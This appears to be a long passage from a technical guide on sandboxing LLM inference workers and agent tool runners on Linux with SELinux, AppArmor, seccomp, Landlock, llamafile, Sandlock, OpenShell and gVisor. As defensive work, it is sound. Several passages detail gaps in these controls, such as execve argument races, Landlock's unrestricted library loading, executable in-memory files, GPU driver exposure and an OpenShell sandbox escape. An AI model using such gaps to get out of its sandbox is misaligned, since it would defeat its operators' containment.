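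A bind mount makes a directory available at a second path, as Podman does with the weights. SELinux again applies the right rules, because the files keep their labels, while AppArmor applies the rules for the new path. If an AppArmor profile lists what it allows, forgetting the new path usually causes a refusal, which the operator will notice, but if the profile allows everything except a few denied paths, the files are accessible through the forgotten path. The default container profile does prevent processes in the container from creating their own mounts.

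**New files in a writable directory.** SELinux and AppArmor can both stop an attacker from executing a program written to a writable directory, as long as the worker has no right to execute files there. SELinux normally gives the new file a label based on the directory, while AppArmor uses the file's path. The worker also shouldn't be allowed to map files from that directory as code, since that would let the attacker load a library into the running process. The default container policies of both systems allow execution in such directories.

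Neither AppArmor nor SELinux reliably stops a permitted interpreter from running an unwanted script. If a tool runner may execute Python, it can run any script it can read, because AppArmor requires only the r permission for the script and SELinux likewise checks only whether Python may read the file. An attacker may not even need a script file, since Python also accepts code on its command line.

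### Upkeep and defaults

AppArmor is easier to maintain than SELinux for a single service. Ubuntu gives this as a reason for choosing AppArmor, and describes SELinux as more comprehensive but significantly more complex. An operator can read the llm-worker profile in a minute and see that it contains no execution mode. To check the same thing in SELinux, the operator has to search the compiled policy.

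AppArmor's tools can also draft a profile from a trial run. aa-genprof creates one interactively, and aa-logprof suggests changes based on later denials. Like audit2allow, they can suggest rules that permit an attacker's actions if an attack happens during the trial. But their suggestions can be narrower, because an AppArmor rule can allow a single program instead of every program with the same label.

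Because AppArmor rules refer to file paths, a profile may need a new rule if a software update moves the GPU libraries to another directory. Operators sometimes avoid having to add rules by using broad wildcards, which make the profile less strict.

SELinux is clearly better at separating containers from each other, because it can give each one its own categories automatically. With AppArmor, an operator can write a separate profile for each container, but by default Docker containers all share one profile, docker-default. Red Hat's argument that AppArmor can't keep containers apart at all is therefore too strong, but it is a fair criticism of the default. The shared profile even allows processes in different containers to inspect each other's memory, although they normally can't, because each container can see only its own processes.

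The choice between SELinux and AppArmor usually depends on the distribution. Debian and Ubuntu use AppArmor by default, according to cb.vu's *SELinux and AppArmor*, a guide for administrators. The guide recommends using whichever system the distribution provides. This is sensible advice for an LLM service because a well-written policy in either system can stop the inference worker from starting a shell, and switching means giving up the policies the distribution has already tested.

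Even with the default system, an operator has to check which features it supports. Debian's *apparmor.d* shows that Debian 13, which Synacktiv uses, has AppArmor 4.1.0, and warns that Debian does not yet support some features. If the kernel lacks support for a detailed network rule, AppArmor may replace it with a broader one. A rule meant to limit a tool runner to one address and port could then allow TCP connections to any address. The operator should test the restriction by having the runner try to connect somewhere else.

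## Blocking execution from inside: seccomp, Landlock and no_new_privs

An SELinux or AppArmor policy normally stays the same for as long as a process runs, but an inference worker needs fewer rights after start-up. During start-up it may have to run a compiler and open many files, and afterwards it mostly computes. The worker's own code can give up rights as soon as start-up ends. Linux provides three ways to do this without root: the no_new_privs flag, seccomp filters and Landlock.

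### Who sets the limits

An administrator's policy protects the machine from a program regardless of who wrote it. A program can also place limits on itself, which helps if the program is benign but an attacker later takes it over. The attacker's code can't remove these limits because the kernel provides no way to undo them.

A limit that a program imposes on itself gives no protection from a dishonest author, who can leave it out. Mozilla.ai's *Security*, a page about the inference program llamafile, acknowledges this about llamafile's own sandbox and suggests running a copy from an untrusted source inside another sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

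The limit also does not restrict code that runs before it is in place. If a worker loads a poisoned model file before restricting itself, the code in the file runs with all the worker's original rights. Where possible, developers should therefore block network connections before loading the model, even if the worker still needs to open files.

A tool broker can also apply the same three mechanisms from outside, by forking, restricting the child, and only then executing the runner's program. The restrictions survive execve, so they hold even if the program's author is untrusted. Docker and systemd apply seccomp filters to containers and services this way.

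### What no_new_privs does

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process with the no_new_privs flag set cannot gain privileges through execve. A set-user-ID program such as sudo therefore runs with the caller's user ID, and capabilities attached to a program file have no effect. Every child inherits the flag, and no process can clear it.

The no_new_privs flag does not stop a worker from starting a shell. It also takes away no rights the process already has, so a root process with the flag is still root. A process with the flag can still receive an open file from another process over a socket.

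A process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN must set no_new_privs before it can install a seccomp filter, because the filter stays in place when the process executes another program. Without this flag, a user could start a set-user-ID program under a filter that skips the program's request to give up root but reports success. The program would then continue running as root. Landlock has the same requirement.

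*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) reports a test on web portals that give researchers access to shared computers. The testers copied sudo, with its set-user-ID bit, into a directory that their Landlock rules allowed. All attempts to use sudo under Landlock failed, probably at least partly because of the no_new_privs flag.

### Filtering system calls

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at every system call the process makes. It receives the number of the call, the processor architecture and the call's arguments as plain numbers, and returns an action. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* gives eight actions:

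| Action | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process |
| Kill thread | Ends the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error code |
| Notify | Passes the call to a supervising process |
| Trace | Passes the call to a debugger |
| Log | Logs the call and carries it out |
| Allow | Carries out the call |

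A process can have several filters. If they return different actions, the kernel takes the one highest in the table, so a later filter can't loosen an earlier one.

A filter that bans the starting of programs could work like this:

```
if the architecture is not x86-64:     kill the process
if the call is execve or execveat:     return the error EPERM
otherwise:                             allow the call
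```

The first line matters because call numbers differ between architectures. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, execve is number 59. The same kernel may also accept 32-bit calls, in which execve is number 11, so a filter that looked only for 59 would miss the 32-bit version. The kernel's developers say the biggest pitfall of these filters is failing to check the architecture.

A seccomp filter can ban execve entirely, but it can't allow /usr/bin/python3 while refusing /bin/sh. A process passes the program's path to execve as a pointer, the address in memory where the path is stored. The filter receives only this address and can't read the path itself.

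This limit is deliberate, because a program could change the text between the filter's check and the kernel's use of it. It also means that the filter above refuses every execve call whatever the path, even for a renamed shell or a newly written program that would get past some AppArmor deny rules.

The kernel's developers designed seccomp filters to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach. They stress that a filter is not a sandbox in itself and recommend combining it with other measures, such as a security module.

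### Banning execve once the server is running

A launcher can't install this filter and then start the server, because starting the server takes an execve call. The server has to install the filter itself after it starts. When an operator gives systemd a list of allowed system calls, systemd always permits execve for the same reason, so such a list never bans spawning.

In a server with several processes, each process has to install the filter itself. A child inherits a filter only if its parent installed it before creating the child. If vLLM's main process banned execve after start-up, its GPU workers would already be running and could still start a shell.

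Threads raise a similar problem because a seccomp filter, by default, covers only the thread that installs it and that thread's future children. An inference server usually has many threads by the time a model has loaded, and an intruder needs only one unfiltered thread to evade the filter. Developers should therefore use the seccomp option that applies the filter to all threads.

If nobody can change the server's code, a launcher can use Landlock to let only a few named files execute. These usually have to include the server's program and the dynamic loader, which loads shared libraries when a program starts. The loader can run other programs that it can read, so this is weaker than a ban on execution. An SELinux or AppArmor policy is a better choice for a server that doesn't restrict itself.

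### Why banning new processes is harder

A developer might want to stop an inference server from creating processes as well as starting programs. But the server needs threads, and Linux uses the clone call to create both threads and processes. Flags in the call determine which one the kernel creates.

The older clone call takes its flags as a plain argument, so a seccomp filter can allow new threads and refuse new processes. The newer clone3 call takes them in a structure in memory, and the filter receives only a pointer to it, so it can't check them. The usual solution is to refuse clone3 with ENOSYS, the error code for an unknown system call. The standard C library then falls back to clone, and the filter can check the flags.

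Banning fork as well as execve adds modest protection. A forked child runs the same program under the same restrictions as its parent, so an attacker who cannot call execve gains little from forking except a copy that may survive if the original crashes. The ban does stop an attacker from flooding the machine with processes. Linux's per-user process limit is less suitable for this because it also counts threads.

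### Landlock's rules for files

Landlock can distinguish between programs because it works at the same kernel hooks as SELinux and AppArmor, where the kernel has already found the actual file. A process defines its own rules and applies them to itself. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process first lists the actions it wants Landlock to control, known as handled actions, and then adds rules that grant some of these actions for particular files or directories. Landlock refuses any handled action that no rule grants, and does not restrict any other actions.

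Executing a file is one of these actions. If a process lists reading, writing and executing as handled, and its only rule grants reading and executing under /usr, it can run the programs installed there but can't write anywhere. If the rule grants only reading, the process can't execute those programs. If the process doesn't list executing as handled, Landlock doesn't restrict execution at all.

A process can add more rulesets later, up to 16 layers, but can never remove one. An access has to pass every layer, as well as the permission bits and any SELinux or AppArmor policy. Child processes inherit all the layers. In the science gateway test, users could still open a shell from inside the vi editor, but the shell had the same restrictions as the editor.

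Landlock has several gaps that matter for an LLM service:

- Files that a process opened before restricting itself stay usable. A worker can open the weights first and then give up the right to open anything, but a forgotten descriptor for a file of keys stays usable too.
- The execute right does not cover shared libraries. A process can load a library with the right to read it, so an intruder may be able to load code from a writable directory into the running worker.
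- Landlock can't explicitly restrict files outside the visible file system. This probably includes programs that exist only in memory, so a complete ban on spawning also needs a seccomp filter.
- Some operations, such as looking up a file's size or changing its permissions, are outside Landlock's control. The gateway testers point out that a program could guess names in a forbidden directory and learn which ones exist.
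- Network rules refer to ports, not addresses. A runner that may connect to port 443 can reach any web server in the world.

The available restrictions also depend on which version of Landlock's interface the kernel supports. Version 4 added rules for TCP connections, version 8 added the option to restrict all threads at once, and version 10 added rules for UDP. The gateway testers in 2025 still had to block UDP by other means.

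Salaün advises programs to use whatever restrictions the kernel supports and to carry on without the rest. This is sensible for software that has to run on many people's computers, but risky for an inference worker that must have no network access, because on an old kernel the worker would start normally without the restriction. Such a worker should refuse to start if the kernel doesn't support the restriction.

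### A writable set and a read-only set

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, give a compact formal example of a Landlock ruleset. They train agents that solve tasks by writing shell commands, and each command runs in a sandbox. W is the task's working directory, and P is a fixed set of system directories. In slightly simplified notation, the ruleset is:

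```
Ruleset = { (p, R_ro) for every p in P }  ∪  { (W, R_rw) }

R_ro = { ReadFile, ReadDir, Execute }
R_rw = R_ro ∪ { WriteFile, Make*, Remove* }
```

Each pair consists of a directory and the rights that Landlock grants there. Make* and Remove* stand for the rights to create and delete various kinds of files. The sandbox is supposed to guarantee that a command and all its descendants write only in W and read only in W and P. Suppose that W is /work/task1 and that P contains /usr and /lib:

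| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Read a file in /usr/share | Allowed |
| Create /work/task1/result.csv | Allowed |
| Change a program in /usr/bin | Refused |
| Read an SSH key in a home directory | Refused |
| Execute /usr/bin/python3 | Allowed |
| Execute a program that the agent wrote to /work/task1 | Allowed |

The last two rows follow from the Execute right in both sets. Su and Wen want the agent to run programs, and the sandbox itself starts bash after setting no_new_privs and applying the ruleset. A tool runner that needs only the installed programs should have Execute for P but not for W. An inference worker should have it for neither, but its ruleset should still list Execute as a handled action.

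The guarantee about writing depends on Landlock's truncation right, which the specification doesn't mention. Truncation shortens or empties a file. Landlock treats it separately from writing, and Salaün strongly recommends specifying both together. If Su and Wen's program does not handle truncation, a command could empty a file outside W, provided the file's ordinary permissions allow it.

Landlock provides only part of this sandbox. A separate network namespace with no outside connection blocks the command's network access, and a parent process ends the command when its time runs out.

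### llamafile's server

llamafile packages llama.cpp, and often a model as well, in a single executable file. Its server restricts itself by default, so it is a working example of an inference server that gives up the right to start programs. It uses two functions modelled on the operating system OpenBSD. On Linux, pledge installs a seccomp filter, and unveil sets up Landlock rules.

The developer of a program passes pledge a list of the groups of system calls that the program still needs. llamafile's server keeps three:

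| Group | What the server can still do |
|---|---|
| stdio | Use its memory and the files and connections it already has open |
| anet | Accept incoming connections, but not make outgoing ones |
| rpath | Open files for reading |

After start-up, the server therefore cannot connect to another machine, write or delete files, fork, or execute a program. An operator who turns on a prompt cache or saved sessions gives the server write access to the directories that store them.

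Mozilla.ai considers the ban on outgoing connections the most valuable restriction because it keeps an intruder from sending data out. But as with Synacktiv's server, an attacker who can send requests may still get data out through the server's responses. By default, that data could come from any file the server's account can read, including SSH keys if the server runs under a person's own account.

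The option `--confine-reads` reduces this risk by using Landlock to limit reading to the program itself, the directories that hold the weights and a few other files the server needs. It allows the whole model directory because large models often consist of several files, so the operator should keep nothing else there. The option also blocks requests that refer to files elsewhere. On some network file systems that Landlock can't control, llamafile skips the confinement, logs this and keeps only the filter.

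On Linux, a blocked system call returns the error EPERM ("operation not permitted") and the server keeps running, so one harmless but unexpected call doesn't end every user's conversation. An attacker's code also keeps running, as it does after SELinux or AppArmor refuses an action. On OpenBSD, the kernel kills the process instead.

An operator can easily run llamafile without its sandbox and not notice. The default mode, which combines a chat window and a server in one process, has no sandbox because the chat window has to connect to the server. There is also no sandbox on macOS, on Windows, on Linux kernels that are too old, or when the server uses a GPU. llamafile logs a notice in these cases. Turning on server-side tools allows outgoing connections, although writing and executing stay blocked.

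An operator can check whether a running server has an active seccomp filter by reading /proc/PID/status, where PID is the server's process ID. The value after "Seccomp" is 2 if a filter is active. Each thread has a similar file, and in llamafile's own tests, every server thread had the filter.

### Sandlock's division of work

A fixed list of rights suits an inference server, whose needs are predictable, better than it suits an agent's commands. Installing a software package requires network access, for example, but running its tests usually doesn't. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) presents a sandbox for such commands that runs without root or containers and is meant for agents on a developer's own computer.

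Sandlock leaves a decision to the kernel if the answer is known before the program starts, and otherwise passes it to a supervisor, a separate process that watches over the sandboxed program:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which directories the program may read or write | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it may connect to | Landlock |
| Which system calls it may never make | Seccomp filter |
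| Which hosts or web addresses it may contact | Supervisor |
| Whether to react to the arguments of an execve call | Supervisor |
| Whether to keep or discard the files it changed | Supervisor |

To start a command, Sandlock forks a child process and restricts it with Landlock, then with a seccomp filter. The child waits until the supervisor is ready before it executes the command. When the program makes a system call that needs a decision, the filter returns seccomp's "notify" action. The kernel pauses the call and informs the supervisor, which can refuse it, let it continue, or perform the operation itself.

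Sandlock won't run on versions of Landlock's interface older than 6. It also blocks any operation it can't check safely. This is stricter than Salaün's advice and suits a sandbox whose whole purpose is to contain untrusted code.

The supervisor can also limit the number of processes without counting threads, because it can read the flags of a clone3 call from memory. If the program exceeds the limit, the call returns an error.

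### When an argument changes after the check

A supervisor can read the path in an execve call, which a filter can't, but this introduces a race. Suppose that a supervisor allows a tool runner to start the program sort but no shell:

1. One thread calls execve with a pointer to the text "/usr/bin/sort".
2. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor reads the text from the runner's memory and approves the call.
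4. Another thread replaces the text with a different path.
5. The kernel continues the call, reads the text again and starts the other program.

The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that the notification mechanism is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy", and an earlier copy of the page gives this race as a reason. Salaün also warns that sandboxes that make decisions outside the kernel can suffer from races.

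Wang and Zheng handle the race in two ways. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the program's socket. The kernel never rereads the original address in the program's memory, so changing it after that has no effect.

The supervisor can't do the same for execve, because the call has to replace the program in the process that made it. Instead, the supervisor stops every thread and process that shares the caller's memory before it reads the arguments, so nothing can change them until the kernel has read them again. If the system doesn't let the supervisor stop these processes, Sandlock denies the execve. Sandlock never bases a decision on a path read from memory, and leaves all path rules to Landlock.

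Even with the race closed, Wang and Zheng treat a program's name and arguments as a signal, not a boundary. A rule against curl doesn't stop code that runs a renamed copy of curl or downloads a file with Python. In their example, the supervisor flags a command that contains "curl" for review. When a command without "curl" starts, the supervisor withdraws the program's network access. Withdrawing access provides protection because it works whatever the program is called. The supervisor's events can also serve as monitoring data.

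This answers the objection in the manual page for files, because Landlock enforces those rules without the supervisor. It does so less fully for the network, because Landlock can't restrict connections to particular hosts. A rule that permits only one company's servers therefore depends on the supervisor's code being correct.

### Preliminary measurements

Wang and Zheng call their evaluation of Sandlock preliminary. They compared it with no sandbox and with Docker running as root, on one computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18.

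To measure start-up time, they ran the small program echo 20 times and took the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long, which would be about a quarter of a second. For steady operation, they used Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Each figure is the median of five runs with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients:

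| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which Redis answered 99% of requests | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

The differences in throughput are within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the throughput without a sandbox.

Redis is a favourable case for Sandlock because few of its calls need the supervisor. When the supervisor had to handle every message between two programs, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, while Docker took 19. This delay hardly matters for a tool that waits a second for a website, but it could matter for one that exchanges thousands of small messages.

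The start-up figure is the most relevant one for an LLM service because a broker may launch a new runner for every tool call, and a quarter of a second each time adds up over a long task. The difference is irrelevant for an inference worker, which can take minutes to load its weights.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, and in all of them Sandlock correctly allowed or refused operations such as reading a file outside the permitted directories. None of the checks tried to exploit the race, so the case for Sandlock's defence against it depends on the design rather than on these results. For hostile users who share one machine, Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines instead.

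### Restricting a tool runner in the right order

In the example service, the front end and the inference worker can ban execve for themselves at the end of start-up, but the broker can't, because it has to launch runners. It could use Landlock to allow only the runner's program, but each runner would inherit the broker's restrictions. If the broker may not open users' spreadsheets, then neither may the runner that has to edit them. SELinux and AppArmor can give the runner rights that the broker lacks, so they are better suited to the broker. The runner can then restrict itself further:

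1. The broker forks, and the child executes the runner's program. SELinux or AppArmor switches it to the runner's domain or profile.
2. The runner sets no_new_privs. If the broker had set the flag earlier, it could have blocked the switch.
3. The runner applies a Landlock ruleset that grants access only to the files and ports its tool needs.
4. If the tool doesn't need other programs, the runner installs a seccomp filter that bans execve for all its threads.
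5. Only now does it open the web page or spreadsheet, which may contain an attacker's data.

A runner that executes shell commands has to skip the fourth step. Its Landlock rules and its domain or profile then determine which programs it can start.

The filter in the fourth step can hide an attack from an operator who watches only for SELinux or AppArmor denials. The kernel runs seccomp filters at the start of a system call, before any SELinux or AppArmor checks. If the filter refuses an execve with an error, those checks never run, so they log no denial. The kernel doesn't log the filter's refusal by default either, so the developer should turn on logging when installing the filter.

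## GPU drivers and the shared kernel

SELinux, AppArmor, seccomp and Landlock are part of the Linux kernel. An inference worker that uses a GPU has to send commands to a large driver in the same kernel. An attacker who finds a bug in the driver may be able to run code in the kernel and disable every policy on the machine.

To use a GPU, the worker opens a device file such as /dev/nvidia0 and makes ioctl calls. An ioctl is a system call that passes a numbered command to a driver, usually with a pointer to a structure of arguments. File permissions, SELinux and AppArmor determine whether the worker may open the device. SELinux rules and seccomp filters can also limit the worker to certain command numbers. None of these controls can detect whether the structure's contents will trigger a bug, and the worker needs many of these commands to allocate GPU memory and run the model.

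On the server that Senges describes, Nvidia's main kernel module took up about 16 MB of memory and a second module, nvidia-uvm, took up 2 MB. An operator can keep the service's other processes away from this code by not giving them the device files, but the worker has to use it.

### A model server that started modprobe

Kernel modules are pieces of code that Linux can load while it is running. When Senges used a llama.cpp program built for CUDA to list the available GPUs, the nvidia-uvm module appeared in the kernel, although he had not loaded it. He then disabled module loading, a common precaution on production servers because attackers like to use modules to get code into the kernel. The same program now reported an "unknown error" and found no GPU. A trace of its execve calls showed what had happened:

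1. CUDA's start-up code created a child process.
2. The child executed /sbin/modprobe and asked it to load nvidia-uvm.
3. The execve call succeeded, but the kernel refused to load the module.
4. CUDA failed to initialise.

No execution rule was involved here, but if an SELinux or AppArmor policy had stopped the worker from running modprobe, CUDA would have failed in the same way, one step earlier. A worker without root's CAP_SYS_MODULE capability, which modprobe needs to load a module, would also have failed.

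The solution is to load nvidia-uvm at boot. Senges did this by adding the module's name to a configuration file, and CUDA then found the GPU with module loading still disabled. The worker no longer has a legitimate reason to start modprobe, so the operator can block all of the worker's execve calls after start-up.

People have lost a lot of time to this problem because the error message doesn't mention the missing module. In *Unrelaibale cuInit with sandboxes and containers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum that began in 2025, users report that CUDA failed after every reboot in containers and sandboxed desktop programs, including an interface for Ollama. CUDA started working once someone ran a CUDA program outside the sandbox. With later drivers, running nvidia-smi, Nvidia's status tool, was enough. One user eventually noticed that the nvidia_uvm module was present only after this step.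 An operator who doesn't know the cause might give the container more privileges until the error goes away, which would weaken confinement needlessly, since one line in a boot file can fix the problem.

Senges would have preferred to do without the nvidia-uvm module. It provides unified memory, which lets a program move data between ordinary memory and GPU memory as needed. His model fitted entirely into GPU memory, and llama.cpp uses unified memory only if the operator sets an environment variable, but CUDA required the module anyway. From the driver's source code, Senges speculates that CUDA also depends on it to manage its address space and handle GPU memory faults, but Nvidia's documentation doesn't explain this.

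### Who may open the GPU

By default, every account on the server could read and write the GPU's device files. The driver tracks which process owns which part of the GPU's memory, so this access doesn't mean every account can read that memory. But any program on the machine could try to exploit the driver or use up GPU memory.

Nvidia's main module has options that set the owner and permissions of its device files. Senges used them to restrict /dev/nvidia0 and /dev/nvidiactl, the control device, to root. The options had no effect on /dev/nvidia-uvm, which stayed open to everyone. The helper program nvidia-modprobe creates all of these files, but it doesn't apply the module's options to /dev/nvidia-uvm.

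He therefore had systemd watch for each device file and correct its permissions when it appeared. An access control list on the file then adds individual users. For two model servers with one GPU each, running as users 101000 and 201001, the lists look like this:

| Device file | User 101000 | User 201001 |
|---|---|---|
| /dev/nvidia0 | Read and write | None |
| /dev/nvidia1 | None | Read and write |
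| /dev/nvidiactl | Read and write | Read and write |
| /dev/nvidia-uvm | Read and write | Read and write |

These lists are ordinary Unix permissions, so they work with any security module, and an operator can check them with one command. A device file exists briefly before its permissions are corrected. A process that opens it during that time keeps its access, so untrusted programs should start only after the correction.

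The last two rows of the table show the weak point. Each server can open only its own GPU, but CUDA requires both to open nvidia-uvm, which manages memory for all the GPUs in the machine. Senges worries that an attacker in one server could exploit a bug in nvidia-uvm to reach the other server's data. An SELinux or AppArmor rule wouldn't help, because it would have to let both servers use the device.

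### Vulkan instead of CUDA

llama.cpp can also use the GPU through Vulkan, which doesn't need nvidia-uvm. Senges compared the two using gpt-oss-120b on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q. The figures are tokens per second:

| Test | CUDA | Vulkan | CUDA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 8,705 | 7,976 | 9.1% |
| Read 8,192 tokens | 8,980 | 8,205 | 9.5% |
| Read 16,384 tokens | 8,724 | 8,091 | 7.8% |
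| Read 32,768 tokens | 8,275 | 7,643 | 8.3% |
| Read 65,536 tokens | 7,295 | 6,755 | 8.0% |
| Read 131,072 tokens | 5,514 | 5,404 | 2.0% |
| Generate 128 tokens | 217.7 | 217.4 | 0.2% |

Users would hardly notice the difference, because most of the time usually goes into generating the answer. At these rates, reading a prompt of 2,048 tokens and writing an answer of 500 takes:

CUDA: 2,048 / 8,705 + 500 / 217.7 = 2.53 seconds

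Vulkan: 2,048 / 7,976 + 500 / 217.4 = 2.56 seconds

Senges ran the CUDA test directly on the host and the Vulkan test in a container, so if the container slowed anything down, the true gap is smaller. The test also covers only one model and one GPU. A service that mostly reads long documents and gives short answers would lose more speed than this example suggests.

Senges switched to Vulkan and added nvidia-uvm and three modules for displays and fast networking to a list of modules that Linux should not load automatically. Root can still load a listed module by name, so disabling module loading once the server has booted is also sensible.

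The two servers still share nvidiactl. Senges considers this much less dangerous, because a process can use it to discover GPUs and request access to one, but not to run computations or read GPU memory. The driver still checks the permissions of the individual GPU's device file. However, the driver uses the same code to handle ioctl calls to both kinds of device, so a bug there could affect either.

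Vulkan is a good choice for llama.cpp, but many operators can't use it. vLLM, for example, normally uses CUDA on Nvidia GPUs. These operators can still give each group of users a separate machine if the data is sensitive enough.

### llamafile runs without its sandbox

llamafile's server, which normally gives up the right to start programs, skips its sandbox entirely when it loads software for a GPU. Mozilla.ai explains that the GPU driver needs ioctl calls and device files that none of llamafile's groups of permitted system calls include. It also acknowledges that GPU servers are the common case in production, so the people with the most to protect are likely to be running without the sandbox. An operator can force llamafile to use the CPU and keep the sandbox, but this is too slow for many large models.

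Some restrictions still work when a process uses the GPU. A seccomp filter can allow ioctl and still refuse execve, and Docker's default filter works with GPU containers. llamafile, however, offers only a few fixed combinations of rights, and none of them suits a GPU. An operator can impose the missing limits from outside with an AppArmor profile like the one for the example worker.

### What a GPU changes in OpenShell

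OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source sandbox for agents. It runs an agent under an unprivileged account, restricts its file access with Landlock and its system calls with seccomp, and sends its network traffic through a proxy that blocks unlisted destinations. According to Nvidia's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026), the `--gpu` option gives the sandbox a GPU without relaxing any part of the security policy.

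A change to OpenShell's code contradicts this. CUDA writes its threads' names to files in /proc, the directory through which Linux provides information about processes. OpenShell's Landlock rules made /proc read-only, so CUDA failed to start. In June 2026, eight days before the date on Nvidia's page, *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026) solved this by making /proc writable in every sandbox with a GPU, even if the operator's policy lists it as read-only. The example policy in Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* lists it that way, so an operator who copies it and adds a GPU gets weaker rules than the file shows, although OpenShell logs the change.

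An earlier draft of the same change, elezar's *fix(sandbox): restore GPU filesystem baseline* (2026), was stricter. It granted only the right to write to files in /proc and kept the policy entry read-only. An even narrower version, limited to the files of the process's own threads, failed because a CUDA program may start after Landlock has applied its rules, for instance as the child of a shell script. The path /proc/self then refers to a different process from the one the rule covers. The developers left finer control for a later change.

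The practical loss is probably small, because ordinary permissions still apply in /proc and an unprivileged process can change little there apart from its own entries. But the case shows why an operator should check the restrictions on a running sandbox rather than rely on the policy file alone.

A continuing ban on memfd_create, a system call that creates a file in memory, may have caused another CUDA failure. An OpenShell user with an RTX 5080 blamed this ban, reporting that nvidia-smi and Vulkan worked in a GPU sandbox but every CUDA program failed with error 304.

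OpenShell has good reason to ban this call. Verkamp, Xu and Sarai explain in *Introduction of non-executable mfd* that Linux has always made such files executable. An attacker can therefore write a program into one and run it, even on a system that is supposed to execute only files from a protected disk.

The user's evidence suggests that the blocked memfd_create call caused the failure, but doesn't prove it. Both the call and the CUDA program worked in the same container outside OpenShell's process restrictions, and turning off Landlock didn't help. However, leaving the process restrictions also removes all the other seccomp rules. elezar saw the same error 304 when the rule for /proc was too narrow, and a basic CUDA test passed once that rule was wider. The two failures may have different causes, or perhaps only some CUDA programs need files in memory.

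The user proposed allowing memfd_create only with an option that makes the file non-executable. A seccomp filter can check for this option, but the fix works only if Nvidia's software sets it. Linux also has a system setting, vm.memfd_noexec, that makes these files non-executable when a program doesn't specify either way. Combining this setting with a filter that refuses requests for executable files would be more dependable. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists memfd_create among the calls that OpenShell always blocks and gives no exception for GPU sandboxes.

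On Kubernetes, OpenShell offers another protection by mapping root in a container to an unprivileged user on the host, but a GPU can complicate this. Nvidia has not verified that the mapping works with its GPU plugin and advises operators to test it first. In OpenShell's introduction, Nvidia labels GPU support as a whole experimental.

### When the enforcing code has a bug

An attacker who runs code in the kernel can change a process's user ID or SELinux label, remove its seccomp filter and read the memory of every other process. The division into front end, worker, broker and runner then gives no protection on that machine. Not every sandbox escape goes this far, and the remaining protection depends on where the bug is:

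| Location of the bug | What an attacker may gain | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| General kernel code | Control of the kernel | Only limits outside this kernel |
| GPU driver | Control of the kernel, or other users' data on the GPU | Only limits outside this kernel, if the attacker controls it |
| SELinux or AppArmor | A way around its policy, or control of the kernel | File permissions and seccomp, if only the policy fails |
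| Container software | Access to the host with that software's rights | SELinux or AppArmor, and separate user IDs |
| A sandbox's own program | The rights of that program | Any limits the operator has placed on it from outside |

The last row applies to OpenShell. stack.watch's *NVIDIA OpenShell Linux Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes CVE-2026-65093, a flaw published in August that could let an attacker escape the sandbox in versions up to 0.0.33. In this class of flaw, a program looks for a library or other resource in a place that an outsider can influence. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) rates its severity 9.9 out of 10. Even when Landlock and seccomp work correctly, they can fail to contain an agent if an attacker can manipulate the program that sets them up.

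Because of bugs like these, a mandatory policy is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. The policy is still useful because an intruder in the worker needs a second bug to get past it, and the rules limit where the intruder can look for one. For example, a seccomp filter can make much of the kernel's general code unreachable, but it can't block the driver functions that the model needs.

Operators should therefore install kernel and driver updates promptly, even though this usually means restarting the server and reloading the model. They should also assume that a single attack could compromise every container on a machine. A shared kernel is a weak boundary between customers who must never see each other's prompts, even with a carefully written SELinux policy.

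### gVisor's driver proxy

gVisor puts another program between a container and the host's kernel. This program, the sentry, handles the container's system calls itself and makes a limited set of calls to the host when necessary. A seccomp filter restricts the sentry, so an attacker who takes it over still can't reach most of the host's kernel. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw that an application in gVisor can't exploit because the sentry handles the relevant calls.

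For a GPU, gVisor adds a driver proxy named nvproxy:

1. The worker makes an ioctl call to a GPU device.
2. nvproxy checks whether it supports this command for the installed driver version.
3. It copies the command's data into the sentry's memory and translates any pointers and file descriptors.
4. It makes the corresponding ioctl call to Nvidia's driver on the host.

nvproxy does not reimplement the driver. If Nvidia's driver has a bug in a command that nvproxy passes on, an attacker in the container can still exploit it. If the bug is in an unsupported command, gVisor blocks the call. The proxy also doesn't check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes. gVisor's developers are open about this and tell operators to keep updating the driver.

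gVisor makes available only the individual GPUs, nvidiactl and nvidia-uvm, so a CUDA worker still shares the device that worried Senges. Vulkan requires the operator to enable a group of graphics functions that is off by default and makes more of the driver reachable. It is therefore not obvious that Senges's switch to Vulkan would improve security as much here.

Passing commands straight through keeps the proxy fast. gVisor's developers describe the slowdown for GPU-bound work as negligible, but don't give measurements on that page. The main drawback is limited compatibility. Nvidia can change the format of its commands with any release, so nvproxy needs explicit support for each driver version and rejects unsupported ones. It also supports only certain GPUs and functions. When Nvidia publishes an urgent security fix, an operator may have to wait for gVisor to support the new version. gVisor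 can force the use of an older format, but its developers don't support this.

### Virtual machines with their own GPU

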